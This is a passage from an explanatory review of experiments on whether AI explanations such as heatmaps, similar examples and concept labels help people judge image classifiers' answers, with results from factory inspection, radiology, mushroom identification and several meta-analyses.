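To see whether heatmaps help only experts, Senoner and colleagues gave the circuit boards to people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Of the 861 who started, 430 remained in the analysis. The rest dropped out, failed the tutorial, ran out of time or gave unusable answers. One group worked without AI and reached a balanced accuracy of 72.4%.

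| | Balanced accuracy, score only | Balanced accuracy, with heatmap | Wrong answers overruled, score only | Wrong answers overruled, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers | 88.6% | 96.3% | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Online participants | 81.4% | 87.6% | 65.8% | 79.1% |

Heatmaps improved the online participants' balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, with a 95% interval of 2.8 to 9.7. The workers' gain of 7.7 points is well inside that range, so there is no good evidence that experts gained more from heatmaps than novices did. This is not very surprising, because everyone had a faultless board to compare with, so even novices could spot a missing component once they knew where to look. The researchers did not test laypeople on the X-rays because healthy chests differ too much for a reference picture to help.

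The experienced workers overruled about 20 percentage points more of the AI's wrong answers than online participants did, with or without heatmaps. Online participants with heatmaps also scored well below the AI's 95.6%, so most of them would have done better to accept all its answers.

Expertise could help in at least three ways: experts know the task, they may know more about AI, and they may care more about getting the answer right. Knowledge of AI is an unlikely explanation here, because the factory workers rated their familiarity with AI lower than the online participants did (group averages of 2.4 to 2.9 on a five-point scale, compared with about 3.5). Motivation doesn't explain the difference well either. The online participants reported working harder (about 5.2 out of 7, compared with 4.0), and they could earn a bonus of up to $3 on top of their $5, while the workers got only their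 normal pay.

The workers' knowledge of the boards is therefore the most likely reason for their better results. But participants rated their own effort, and people who take surveys for money may have reasons to exaggerate it. The workers also did the task at the factory, where they may have felt more responsible for the outcome than someone at home.

### Matching hotel rooms

*Evaluating the Impact of AI-Generated Visual Explanations on Decision-Making for Image Matching* (Wazzan, Wright and colleagues, 2025) looked at knowledge of AI more directly. The study used TraffickCam, a search engine that helps analysts investigate human trafficking by identifying the hotel room in a photograph. The user submits a picture, and the system returns pictures from a large database, ranked by similarity. The top results may be wrong because rooms in different hotels can look nearly identical.

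The 54 participants, recruited on a college campus, tried to identify four rooms, two easy and two hard. A randomly chosen group could press a button to see a heatmap of the regions that contributed most to the match between two pictures. Participants submitted a ranked list of hotels for each room and scored 1 if the right hotel came first, one half if it came second, and so on, with 0 if it was missing.

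| | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Score, easy rooms | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Score, hard rooms | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Time, easy rooms | 98 s | 119 s |
| Time, hard rooms | 162 s | 180 s |
| Confidence (1 to 5), easy rooms | 4.29 | 4.36 |
| Confidence (1 to 5), hard rooms | 3.28 | 3.03 |

None of the differences between the two groups was significant. Almost everyone got the easy rooms right, so those rooms could hardly have shown a benefit. For the hard rooms, the margin of error ranges from slight harm to a gain of about 0.2. Wazzan and colleagues calculated that 50 people would be enough to detect a medium-sized effect, but a simple comparison of two groups would need about 70 people in each to detect one as reliably.

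The researchers also excluded seven people who had access to heatmaps but never opened one. This left 19 people in the heatmap group, compared with 26 in the other group. It also undid some of the benefit of random assignment, because people who choose to open heatmaps may differ from people who don't, and the comparison group still included both kinds.

Even so, there are good reasons why a heatmap would help less here than on a circuit board. One of the researchers' examples compares rooms in two different hotels. The heatmap highlights the decorative scarves on the beds, which look alike at first but have different stripes. The lamps, which are outside the highlighted area, also differ. The heatmap correctly shows why the system rated the pictures as similar, but the user still has to work out whether the rooms are the same, whereas someone who sees a defect on a circuit board has nothing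 more to work out.

Wazzan and colleagues measured AI literacy by asking participants beforehand to describe how reverse image search works, and two researchers rated the answers as showing high or low literacy. On the hard rooms, the 21 people with high literacy did significantly better than the 24 with low literacy. The high-literacy group concentrated on the images the system had ranked highest and opened heatmaps about half as often (4.2 times compared with 7.9). Several said they used heatmaps to confirm a match they had already found, and one opened them to find out why an odd-looking result had ranked so high.

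People who knew more about AI therefore tended to search better, but there is little sign that their knowledge made the heatmaps more useful. People with high AI literacy had the same median score with and without heatmaps, but they were less confident with them, with a median of 3 out of 5 compared with 4. Seeing that the system had matched two rooms by their bedding might well make an informed user more doubtful. The literacy measure may also reflect more than knowledge of AI, since a student who writes a careful account of image search may be more careful in general.

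No trained image analysts took part, so the study can't show what experience of the task would have added. Participants did seem to learn something about the system from the heatmaps. Afterwards, those who had used them were more likely to explain that the system calculates how similar two pictures are, and less likely to be unsure how it worked. This understanding did not lead to measurably better matches.

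### Does experience protect doctors from wrong advice?

The factory results suggest that task knowledge helps people reject an AI's mistakes. A mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, supports this but also shows how limited the protection can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

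Explanations may widen this gap between novices and experts. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites experiments by Xu and colleagues on skin disease, in which laypeople who saw explanations showed more automation bias, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. But *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which less experienced clinicians benefited most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly. Both could be true, because novices have more to gain or lose from the AI's advice. The result therefore depends on how often the AI in the experiment is wrong.

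Sound clinical tests of heatmaps are rare. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. The median study had ten clinicians, and the reviewers judged only eight to have a low risk of bias.

One of those eight, by Jin and colleagues (2024), is probably the best check on the radiology experiment. Thirty-five neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans, first alone, then with the AI's prediction, and then with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, even though the neurosurgeons had also had another look at the scan by then, which should have favoured the heatmap. They changed some decisions after seeing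 the heatmap, and 31% of those changes were for the worse.

The review also describes a larger mammography experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023), in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Heatmaps did not reduce their reliance on wrong suggestions. The researchers designed the heatmaps by hand, so the experiment tested how radiologists respond to heatmaps, not how well any particular method produces them.

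*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) tested several levels of explanation on 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, and the results were no more encouraging. High confidence scores raised the clinicians' trust but led to overreliance and lower accuracy, while low scores made them slower and more cautious. Ud Din and colleagues describe a paper by the same researchers, also with 28 clinicians, in which adding maps of the tumour's location made diagnoses less accurate than showing the AI's answer alone. The clinicians went through the conditions in sequence, so tiredness or practice may have affected the comparison.

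The most favourable recent figures come from a weaker test. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists improved from 96.7% to 99.9% accuracy with Grad-CAM and read the scans in 25% less time, but they had already read the same scans once without it. Seeing the scans again may explain some of both improvements.

Radiologists still often ask for heatmaps. Those interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* named the heatmap and the confidence level as the most essential information a system could show. But the seven radiologists in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), a study of a muscle disease, complained that the highlights were too broad or in the wrong place, and five of them fully distrusted the model. Distrust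 may be the right response for an expert who can see that a heatmap is poor.

Expertise offers less protection against wrong advice when the explanation looks authoritative and is hard to check at a glance. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model's advice. When the advice came with a supporting citation, physicians who had been wrong adopted right advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% without a citation. But physicians who had been right kept their answer against wrong advice only 35% of the time, compared with 92% without a citation. Questions with and without a citation may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not account for the whole difference.

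## Heatmaps against examples and concepts: identifying mushrooms

A photograph is much quicker to check than a citation, which a physician has to look up to find out whether it supports the advice. If an app identifies a mushroom as a parasol and shows a labelled photograph of one, even someone who knows nothing about mushrooms can compare the mushroom with the photograph. Researchers in Linz, Austria, tested explanations like this and heatmaps on people deciding which mushrooms were safe to eat.

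The researchers chose mushrooms because mistakes are easy to make and can be fatal. *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* explains that only small details may separate an edible species from its poisonous double. It notes that parasols are delicious when breaded and fried, while about 30 grams of death cap can kill.

### Heatmaps and examples together

In *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*, Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues (2023) had 410 people go on a virtual mushroom hunt with a fictitious app called Forestly. The app's answers came from a real image classifier, which the researchers trained on several thousand mushroom pictures and deliberately left imperfect. For each mushroom, the app listed the most likely species with a percentage for each, marked which were edible, and gave an overall edibility score. Participants judged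 whether the mushroom was edible, decided whether to pick it, and rated their trust in the app.

Half of the participants also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap and, for each species on the list, the most similar picture from the training data. Separately, half got a short lesson on how the AI worked. This made four groups, which got the explanations only, the lesson only, both, or neither.

People who saw the explanations made more correct decisions and trusted the AI more appropriately. The lesson had no significant effect. Everyone had seen the percentages, so the explanations helped even people who already had reliability information for each case.

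Knowing more about mushrooms or about AI did not measurably improve performance either. In the circuit-board experiments, by contrast, experienced workers were better at overruling the AI. Perhaps a photograph leaves out much of what mushroom experts rely on, such as smell and texture.

The team repeated the experiment at an art festival, where visitors walked through an artificial indoor forest and scanned model mushrooms with a tablet. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence improves human decision-making* (Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2023) reports data from 328 visitors. Those who were given explanations again did better at judging edibility and deciding what to pick, but this time the explanations had no significant effect on trust or on acceptance of the app.

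The festival game used only the ten mushrooms with the most varied results in a pilot study. Explanations can help more with mushrooms that people disagree about than with ones that nearly everybody gets right, so the benefit might be smaller with a more typical selection.

### How software finds similar pictures and concepts

Neither experiment could show whether the heatmap or the similar pictures had helped. Many festival visitors said they had mostly looked at the pictures, and the researchers got the impression that people found Grad-CAM hard to use. Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024), in *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, therefore tested the explanations separately in an online version of the game. Their 501 participants saw the app with no explanation, with a Grad-CAM heatmap, with the most similar training pictures, or with visual concepts detected inside the network.

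Similar pictures are also called nearest neighbours. A network turns each picture into a long list of numbers before it chooses a label, and pictures that look alike to the network get similar lists. If $f(x)$ is the list for picture $x$, a common measure of the distance between two pictures is

$$d(x, x') = \sqrt{\sum_i \big(f_i(x) - f_i(x')\big)^2}$$

Suppose each list had only three numbers, and the user's picture had 4, 1 and 0. One training picture of a parasol has 3, 1 and 2, and another has 1, 5 and 0. Their distances from the user's picture are about 2.2 and 5, so the app would show the first training picture. It would then repeat the search among pictures of the next species on its list.

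Concepts take more work to produce. Humer and colleagues based theirs on network dissection, which finds what individual units in a network respond to. Each unit produces one of the feature maps that Grad-CAM combines. In its original form, the technique runs the network on many pictures in which people have outlined objects, parts and textures. It labels each unit with the thing whose outlines best match the places where the unit is active. If a unit is active in 100 squares of a picture, a mushroom cap covers 150, and 80 squares belong to both, the match is 80 out of the 170 squares that belong to either, or 47%.

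Humer and colleagues calculated which units mattered most to each classification, gave those units labels related to mushrooms, and showed each label with a map of where its unit was active. The labels indicate what the AI does with the marked area, which a heatmap does not, as Müller (2024) notes in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*.

### What helped people choose

Overall, the nearest examples improved decisions the most. Neither the paper's abstract nor the text of the team's article gives the size of the improvement, so a designer can't tell from the ranking whether examples would prevent many mistakes or only a few.

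The benefit also varied from mushroom to mushroom. Before the experiment, the researchers had sorted the explanations into reassuring ones, which seemed to fit the AI's answer, and concerning ones, such as a heatmap that highlighted only the background. They expected reassuring explanations to help when the AI was right and concerning ones to help when it was wrong.

The results supported this. The abstract reports the pattern for all three kinds of explanation, while the article focuses on the nearest examples and the concepts. It also describes two mushrooms that the AI got wrong and whose nearest examples raised concerns. People who saw those examples decided correctly about these mushrooms much more often.

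This pattern can help users if explanations usually look suspicious when the AI is wrong, but it can harm them if those explanations usually look reassuring. The experiment can't show how often each happens, because the researchers picked the mushrooms by hand to include both kinds of explanation.

### A bird that examples exposed and a dog that they did not

Published examples from a similar experiment show that the same kind of explanation can expose one mistake and support another. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed people a picture with an AI's label and confidence score and asked whether the label was right. Some people also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three nearest training pictures with the same label.

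The AI had labeled one picture of a bee-eater as a lorikeet. The Grad-CAM heatmap highlighted the bird, as it would have if the label had been right. The nearest examples were real lorikeets, which have a blue and orange pattern that bee-eaters lack. Someone who had never heard of either bird could see from the examples that the label was probably wrong.

With dogs, the examples could make a wrong label seem correct. When the AI confused a mountain dog with a Gordon setter, the most similar pictures of the wrong breed showed dogs that laypeople could not tell apart from the one in the photograph.

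The averages reflect both effects. The table shows how often people correctly judged whether the AI's label was right.

| What people saw with the label | Everyday objects and animals | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Confidence score and Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Confidence score and three nearest examples | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On everyday objects and animals, people did significantly better with examples than with Grad-CAM, but on dog breeds they did significantly worse with examples than with the confidence score alone.

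About two thirds of the labels in this test were wrong, partly because a third of the pictures contained small changes designed to fool the network. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how well people would do with ordinary dog photographs, where the AI is right much more often. In that estimate, people with examples scored highest, at 82.9%. A rule that accepted any label with at least 50% confidence scored 81.1%, and people with only confidence scores or with heatmaps did worse.

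This reversal probably happened because examples made people more willing to agree with the AI. Nguyen and colleagues found that people given explanations tended to accept more of its labels. With dog breeds, this helped when most labels were right and hurt when most were wrong. With everyday objects, the examples helped even though most labels were wrong, so people must have used them to catch mistakes.

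All participants, including those with heatmaps, had seen three random pictures of the named class before each question. The advantage of the nearest examples therefore came from their being especially similar, or from people seeing them while deciding. Examples might have had a larger advantage over no pictures at all.

### Why a novice can check an example

To check a heatmap, a user needs to know what should be in the highlighted area. Suppose the app highlights the stem of a mushroom. An expert might know that a parasol's stem has a brown snakeskin pattern and look for it. A novice learns only that the stem affected the network's classification, which doesn't help them tell a parasol from a death cap, since both have stems. A labelled photograph of a parasol shows the novice what the stem should look like, much as the picture of a faultless circuit board helped people without factory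 experience.

How much a user learns from an example depends on how often a wrong label would produce an equally convincing one. Suppose an app is right 80% of the time and its examples look convincing for 95% of right answers but only 30% of wrong ones. After seeing a convincing example, the user can be about 93% sure that the app is right:

$$\frac{0.80 \times 0.95}{0.80 \times 0.95 + 0.20 \times 0.30} \approx 0.93$$

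After an unconvincing example, the chance that the answer is right falls to about 22%. But if examples look convincing for 90% of wrong answers, as they might with close lookalikes, a convincing example raises the chance only from 80% to 81%, though the user may feel much more confident.

Examples also work better when they include the alternatives. In the baggage experiment by Wang and colleagues, the similar examples all came from the class the AI had named, and they exposed fewer wrong answers than a saliency map did. The mushroom app showed a picture for every species on its list, so a user could compare the mushroom with both the nearest parasol and the nearest death cap. This may help explain why examples did better with mushrooms, although X-ray images are also harder to compare than photographs.

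Examples can also carry reliability information. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), which tests whether AI models can stand in for people in experiments on explanations, describes two tasks without images, one using census data. Each nearest-neighbour explanation showed two similar past cases, with the true answer and the AI's prediction for each. If the AI had been wrong about both, the user had good reason to doubt it on the new case. In the human results that the paper uses as its reference, people did better with these cases than with highlighted features in both tasks. With the census data, they did worse with highlighted features than with no AI help.

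But examples don't always help people more than heatmaps do. In *HIVE* (2021), people looked at explanations for four possible labels of a bird photograph and chose the label they thought was correct. When the AI was right, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time with Grad-CAM heatmaps, but only 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet, a network that compares parts of a picture with learned examples called prototypes. Matching small parts of two birds may be harder than comparing whole photographs. When the AI was wrong, people with Grad-CAM chose correctly only 26.4% of the time, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing.

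### When the detected concepts are wrong

Named concepts could in principle help novices even more, because the user can check each one. If the app lists "white gills" and the gills are brown, the user can see that something is wrong, but may draw the wrong conclusion from the error.

Concept bottleneck models detect a set of named features and then base their answer on those features. An exploratory analysis of bird photographs in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) suggests that people who see a wrongly detected feature may reject a correct answer. The chocolate inspectors made a similar mistake when they saw a misplaced box and overruled a correct verdict. Letting people correct the features may reduce this problem.

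Concepts can also make people too willing to agree. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts who did not correct the features agreed with the model 81% of the time, although it was right only about 70% of the time, so they accepted wrong answers in at least about 11% of cases. Experts who could correct the features initially agreed with the model 66% of the time and were more accurate. Among laypeople, concept explanations raised both agreement and accuracy, so some of the gain in accuracy may have come from agreeing with the model more often.

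### Lookalikes and a pretend stew

The network that misidentifies a mushroom also selects the pictures that the user compares it with. If it has never learned to detect the detail that separates two species, it may retrieve a picture that matches in every other respect. The detail may also be missing from the user's photograph, in which case no explanation of the photograph can reveal it. For example, a photograph taken from above can hide the sac at the base of the stem that helps identify a death cap.

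Better-chosen examples could help when the detail is visible. The closest picture may match the user's because of an odd angle or a similar background, without showing what is typical of the species. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) tested a method that favours pictures with features typical of the class. These examples helped non-experts judge the AI's answers, and especially spot its misclassifications, better than ordinary nearest neighbours did. Ratings of how helpful the explanations were did not show a similar pattern.

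The mushroom results also rest on a single classifier and a small set of hand-picked pictures. Testing 501 people gives a fairly precise average for those mushrooms but provides little evidence of how well the explanations would work for other species. The two mushrooms with wrong answers and suspicious examples are far too few to show how reliably people catch such errors.

Participants also only imagined making a stew, and the worst outcome in the game was a message that they had picked something poisonous and might have to order pizza. People picking mushrooms for a real meal might examine the pictures more carefully, or they might ignore the app and leave every doubtful mushroom unpicked.

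The score doesn't reflect the danger of poisoning, because it counts leaving an edible mushroom and picking a poisonous one as equally bad mistakes. An explanation that led people to pick two more edible mushrooms and one more death cap would improve their score. But if poisoning a guest is 1,000 times as bad as leaving an edible mushroom, people should pick a mushroom only when the chance that it is edible exceeds 1,000 in 1,001, or about 99.9%.

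## Why the results differ: evidence pooled across studies

Similar pictures helped people with mushrooms but could mislead them about dogs. Heatmaps helped factory workers catch an AI's mistakes, but showed no sign of helping radiologists do the same. Any one of these results could reflect chance or the researchers' choice of pictures. Reviews that combine many experiments give a better idea of what explanations usually do and when they work.

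### Sixty-eight studies of heatmaps

Müller collected 68 studies, published between 2016 and 2024, that measured how heatmaps affected people's performance. The review covered only heatmaps from real networks, which ruled out hand-placed marks like the boxes in the chocolate factory. In 47 of the studies, researchers compared showing people a heatmap with giving them no explanation. Of these, 26 reported a benefit, 33 no effect and 14 harm. The numbers add up to more than 47 because a study could find a benefit in one condition and no effect in another.

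The counts show that results vary a lot, but they don't measure how much heatmaps help, because a tiny benefit is counted the same as a large one. Müller also set no minimum quality standard for the studies, and only about half of the 68 reported a statistical analysis of people's performance.

Much of the variation in results depended on the task. In studies where people judged the AI, for example by predicting which label it would choose, heatmaps helped mostly when the AI was wrong. In studies where people judged the image with the AI's help, heatmaps helped only when the AI was right.

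Suppose a network has learned to recognise boats by the water around them, and a tester has to predict how it will label a photograph of a boat on a trailer. Without heatmaps, most people would expect the right label, because they can see that it is a boat. A tester who has seen that the heatmaps for earlier pictures all highlighted water can predict a mistake. For a boat at sea, the heatmaps add little, because the tester would have predicted the right label anyway.

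When an AI correctly detects disease in a scan, a heatmap can lead the doctor to a spot they might have missed. But if the AI has raised a false alarm, the heatmap marks healthy tissue, and the doctor may begin to see a problem there. Müller describes a similar pattern in a 2019 study by Sayres and colleagues, where heatmaps made doctors more accurate when the disease was present but led them to diagnose it in healthy patients.

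This means that two experiments on judging images can reach opposite conclusions just because one AI is more accurate than the other. If a heatmap raises people's accuracy by $g$ points when the AI is right and lowers it by $l$ points when the AI is wrong, and the AI is right with probability $p$, the overall change is

$$pg - (1-p)l$$

If people gain 4 points when the AI is right and lose 12 when it is wrong, they do 2.4 points better on average if the AI is right 90% of the time, and 2.4 points worse if it is right 60% of the time.

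The pattern has exceptions. Colin and colleagues (2022) ran three experiments in which people predicted an AI's labels. Heatmaps helped people notice a biased network and learn how a network told two similar kinds of leaf apart, but did not help them predict when a network would confuse two similar species of fox. Müller suggests that the heatmaps looked almost the same whether the network was right or wrong.

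Judging the image is also hard to separate from judging the AI. Müller classified accepting or rejecting an AI's label as judging the AI, and deciding whether a word fits part of a picture as judging the image, but acknowledges that these tasks have the same structure. Classifying such studies differently might weaken the pattern. In the abstract of the 2025 journal version, Müller writes only that the AI's accuracy strongly affected the results, without giving the direction for each task.

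### Does it matter which heatmap people see?

Müller concludes that the choice of heatmap method had surprisingly little effect. In one study, people estimating ages from photographs of faces did as well with distorted heatmaps as with normal ones. Better heatmaps could even be a disadvantage if they made people agree with the AI whether or not it was right.

Of the 38 studies that used more than one version of a heatmap, 18 found that the version made a difference, 9 found that it did not, and the other 11 did not compare them. But the differences were most prominent in tests where people had to name what was in a picture after seeing only its highlighted fragments, whereas users of a real system would normally see the whole picture.

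According to Müller, the quality of a heatmap matters only if people need to know where something is. Someone guessing a person's age already knows to look at the face, and the difficulty is estimating the age from the wrinkles. In a study of experienced chess players, where the location of the important pieces did matter, one method helped and two others made the players worse. Misplaced boxes also did a lot of harm in the chocolate factory. So the choice of method may have seemed unimportant partly because many studies used tasks in which no heatmap could have helped much.

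Müller's review also includes some direct comparisons of heatmaps with reliability information. In a 2023 study by Cau and colleagues, confidence scores led people to agree with the AI more when it was more certain. But people who saw heatmaps agreed more with the AI's uncertain answers, and less with its confident ones, than people who saw no explanation. Adding heatmaps to confidence scores improved performance in some studies but not in others.

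### What explanations add to the AI's answer

A meta-analysis combines the measured effects of many experiments into one average, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The experiments use different tasks, so analysts put the results on a common scale by dividing the difference between two groups' average scores by the spread of individual scores:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation. If $s$ is 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.5 means that one group's share of correct answers was 5 percentage points higher than the other's.

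*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) was the first to pool studies of explanations and decision accuracy. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024) included more experiments, and *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) extended the analysis again. The table shows the average effect of an AI with explanations on accuracy, with 95% intervals.

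| Analysis | Articles | Compared with no AI | Compared with the AI's answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | 9 | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Haag, 2024 | 14 | 0.48 (0.21 to 0.75) | 0.09 (−0.01 to 0.18) |
| Haag, 2026 | 27 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

The conclusion depends on the comparison group. Suppose people get 70% of cases right alone, 74% when they see the AI's answer, and 75% when they see an explanation as well. A company that compared its explained AI with unaided staff could truthfully report a gain of 5 percentage points, but 4 of those would have come from the answer. Only a comparison with people who saw only the answer shows what the explanation added, and in these analyses it added very little.

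Haag's estimate of that addition stayed at 0.09 between 2024 and 2026, but it went from not quite significant to just significant because the extra experiments made it more precise. The three analyses share some experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent analyses would be.

Even 0.09 may be too high. For the 2026 analysis, Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias from problems such as unclear random assignment or excluding participants afterwards. The average benefit over the AI's answer alone was 0.28 in the high-risk experiments and a non-significant 0.05 in the low-risk ones. Leaving out the high-risk experiments reduced the overall effect to 0.07, which was no longer significant.

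Highlighted features, which include heatmaps, had an average effect of 0.11. Similar examples had an effect of 0.07, and counterfactuals, which show what would have to change for the AI to give a different answer, had an effect of −0.02. Only the effect of highlighted features was statistically significant. The three effects did not differ significantly from one another, so the results don't show that heatmaps are better than examples.

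The analyses are even less useful for judging reliability information. Schemmer and colleagues counted confidence scores as explanations, so they put people who saw them in the explanation group. In Haag's 2026 analysis, some people in the comparison group saw confidence scores too. Neither analysis estimates the effect of the scores separately, and neither includes experiments on stated goals.

Haag also left out experiments in which people predicted what a model would do, and Müller found more benefits in the group that includes those experiments. If explanations only make people agree with the AI more, the gains and losses may nearly cancel out in an average.

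The averages are compatible with large effects in particular cases. Schemmer and colleagues calculated that the true effect of explanations compared with the AI's answer alone could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74 in a new setting. Some of the disagreement between experiments may be due to chance, though. In Haag's 2026 analysis, chance could not explain about half of the variation between results, but this share fell to 15% after Haag removed the 5 most unusual of the 68 comparisons. Removing the most extreme results makes almost any set of experiments look more consistent, but this is a large drop for so few comparisons.

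### What the 2026 reviews found about trust

Reviews of trust have also found mixed results. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 publications from January 2023 to June 2025, 20 of which examined explanations. Explanations raised trust in some studies, particularly when heatmaps helped people with complex visual tasks, but made no difference in others. Showing several explanations at once could also increase mental effort.

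Of the 33 studies, 24 measured trust only by asking participants about it, 2 only by observing their behaviour, and 7 by combining questionnaires with other methods. Twelve did not define trust, so some of the disagreement may again come from measuring different things.

Reinhard and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 107 experiments published up to 2025 and found that the same type of explanation helped in some and not in others. They report that confidence scores can help people match their trust to the system's reliability but don't show how the system reached its answer. Nearly all the researchers tested explanations one at a time, and few used a working AI system.

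A survey suggests that people's trust depends more on how accurate they think a system is than on how well they feel they understand it. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, asked 342 people in South Korea about an AI system they had used. Trust was more strongly associated with perceived accuracy (0.49) than with a feeling of understanding (0.39). Both figures are correlations between answers to one questionnaire, and people who already trust a system may rate it as more accurate. Participants who believed their trust was well calibrated also reported relying on the system more, but Rehman did not check whether they were right.

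### Can users check the answer?

Fok and Weld argued in 2023 that explanations improve decisions only if they help people verify the AI's answer. In their account, whether an explanation gives users something to compare with what they can see or already know is more important than how much it reveals about the network.

The account fits many of the successes. Factory workers could compare the highlighted part with a faultless circuit board, and people judging a bee-eater could compare it with pictures of real lorikeets. The account also fits many of the failures. Müller found that people with heatmaps usually did no better than the AI alone, and took this as support for Fok and Weld's view that heatmaps are poorly suited to verification.

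But users can check an explanation correctly and still misjudge the answer. The chocolate inspectors who found a misplaced box empty were right about the explanation, but many then rejected a correct verdict. An explanation can also pass the check when the answer is wrong, as the pictures of similar dogs did. So the account works only if explanations for right and wrong answers look different.

### Is checking worth the effort?

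People may also be able to check an answer but choose not to. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argued that people engage with an explanation when checking takes little effort and the stakes are high enough to make it worthwhile. They tested this with mazes. In a complicated maze, tracing a route that is already drawn takes much less time than finding one. According to the summary in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024), explanations reduced overreliance on the AI in harder mazes if they made its answer easy to verify.

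A simple rule captures both effort and verification. Let $q$ be the chance that the AI is wrong, $v$ the chance that checking would reveal the mistake, $B$ the benefit of correcting it, and $c$ the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile when

$$q\,v\,B > c$$

An explanation can help by raising $v$ or lowering $c$. If the explanation can't reveal mistakes, $v$ is close to zero and even high stakes won't make it useful.

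Experiments can give participants little financial incentive to read explanations and check the AI's answers. Zhang and colleagues paid participants a bonus of one penny for each right answer. Their AI was wrong in 5 of the 19 cases that participants judged with its help, or about 26%. Even a check that always revealed the mistake would have been worth only about a quarter of a penny per case on average. Participants earned about £8 an hour, so they made that much in roughly 1.2 seconds.

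Many participants care about getting the answer right, and a doctor or screener has far more at stake. It is therefore hard to predict professionals' behaviour from experiments with small bonuses. Professionals also give up more when they check the AI's answer, because checking one scan leaves less time for the next.

### Do users read explanations at all?

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* reports that people seemed to pay surprisingly little attention to explanations. Participants predicted which university students would drop out, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. In one case, the AI's explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong option. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed it. In 44.8% of all cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

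The hidden-instruction result probably overstates the neglect. The instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, so participants had little reason to read on. The researchers concluded that they had hidden it too well. Participants who answered quickly were also not careless. Those who made their final choice in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those who took more than 20 seconds, perhaps because participants spent longer on the harder cases.

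In the same experiment, people did not ignore the explanations altogether. Compared with people who saw only the AI's suggestion, they took about 1.9 times as long to decide when given highlights, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4 times as long with text. They also spent about 46% less time on their final decision when the AI agreed with their first answer. They seem to have saved their effort for cases where they might learn something, as the cost account predicts.

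Reading an explanation only when the AI disagrees is sensible if people are usually right. But when a user and the AI make the same mistake, the user sees agreement and moves on without reading the explanation, even if it would have exposed the error.

Verification, cost and neglect are therefore not really rivals. Whether an explanation allows verification determines how much good it could do, and the effort and the stakes influence whether people bother. Neglect is partly the result. Suppose the AI is wrong in 20% of cases, users read half of the explanations, half of those they read would reveal a mistake, and users draw the right conclusion 80% of the time. They would then catch mistakes in

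$$0.20 \times 0.50 \times 0.50 \times 0.80 = 4\%$$

of cases. A few right answers that they wrongly reject would cancel out much of this gain. With numbers like these, the small averages in the meta-analyses are no surprise.

Giving people more to gain from catching mistakes would help to tell the accounts apart. If they then catch more, they had been saving effort. If they read for longer but catch no more, the explanation doesn't let them verify the answer.

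### Hard to find or hard to decide

The verification account implies that explanations should work better on easy decisions, where users know enough to judge them. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 200 people, who read short biographies and chose each person's profession from teacher, professor, physician, surgeon and psychologist. Everyone saw the AI's answer. About half also saw the words that counted most for and against it highlighted, the text equivalent of a heatmap.

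The researchers measured how hard each biography was by how much people disagreed about it without the AI. If $a$ is the share of people who chose the most popular answer, the difficulty is

$$d = 1 - \frac{a - 0.2}{0.8}$$

The score is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if people spread their choices evenly over the five professions. The 14 biographies that the AI got wrong had scores from 0.10 to 0.66. The share of people who had chosen the same answer ranged from 92% on the easiest to about 47% on the hardest.

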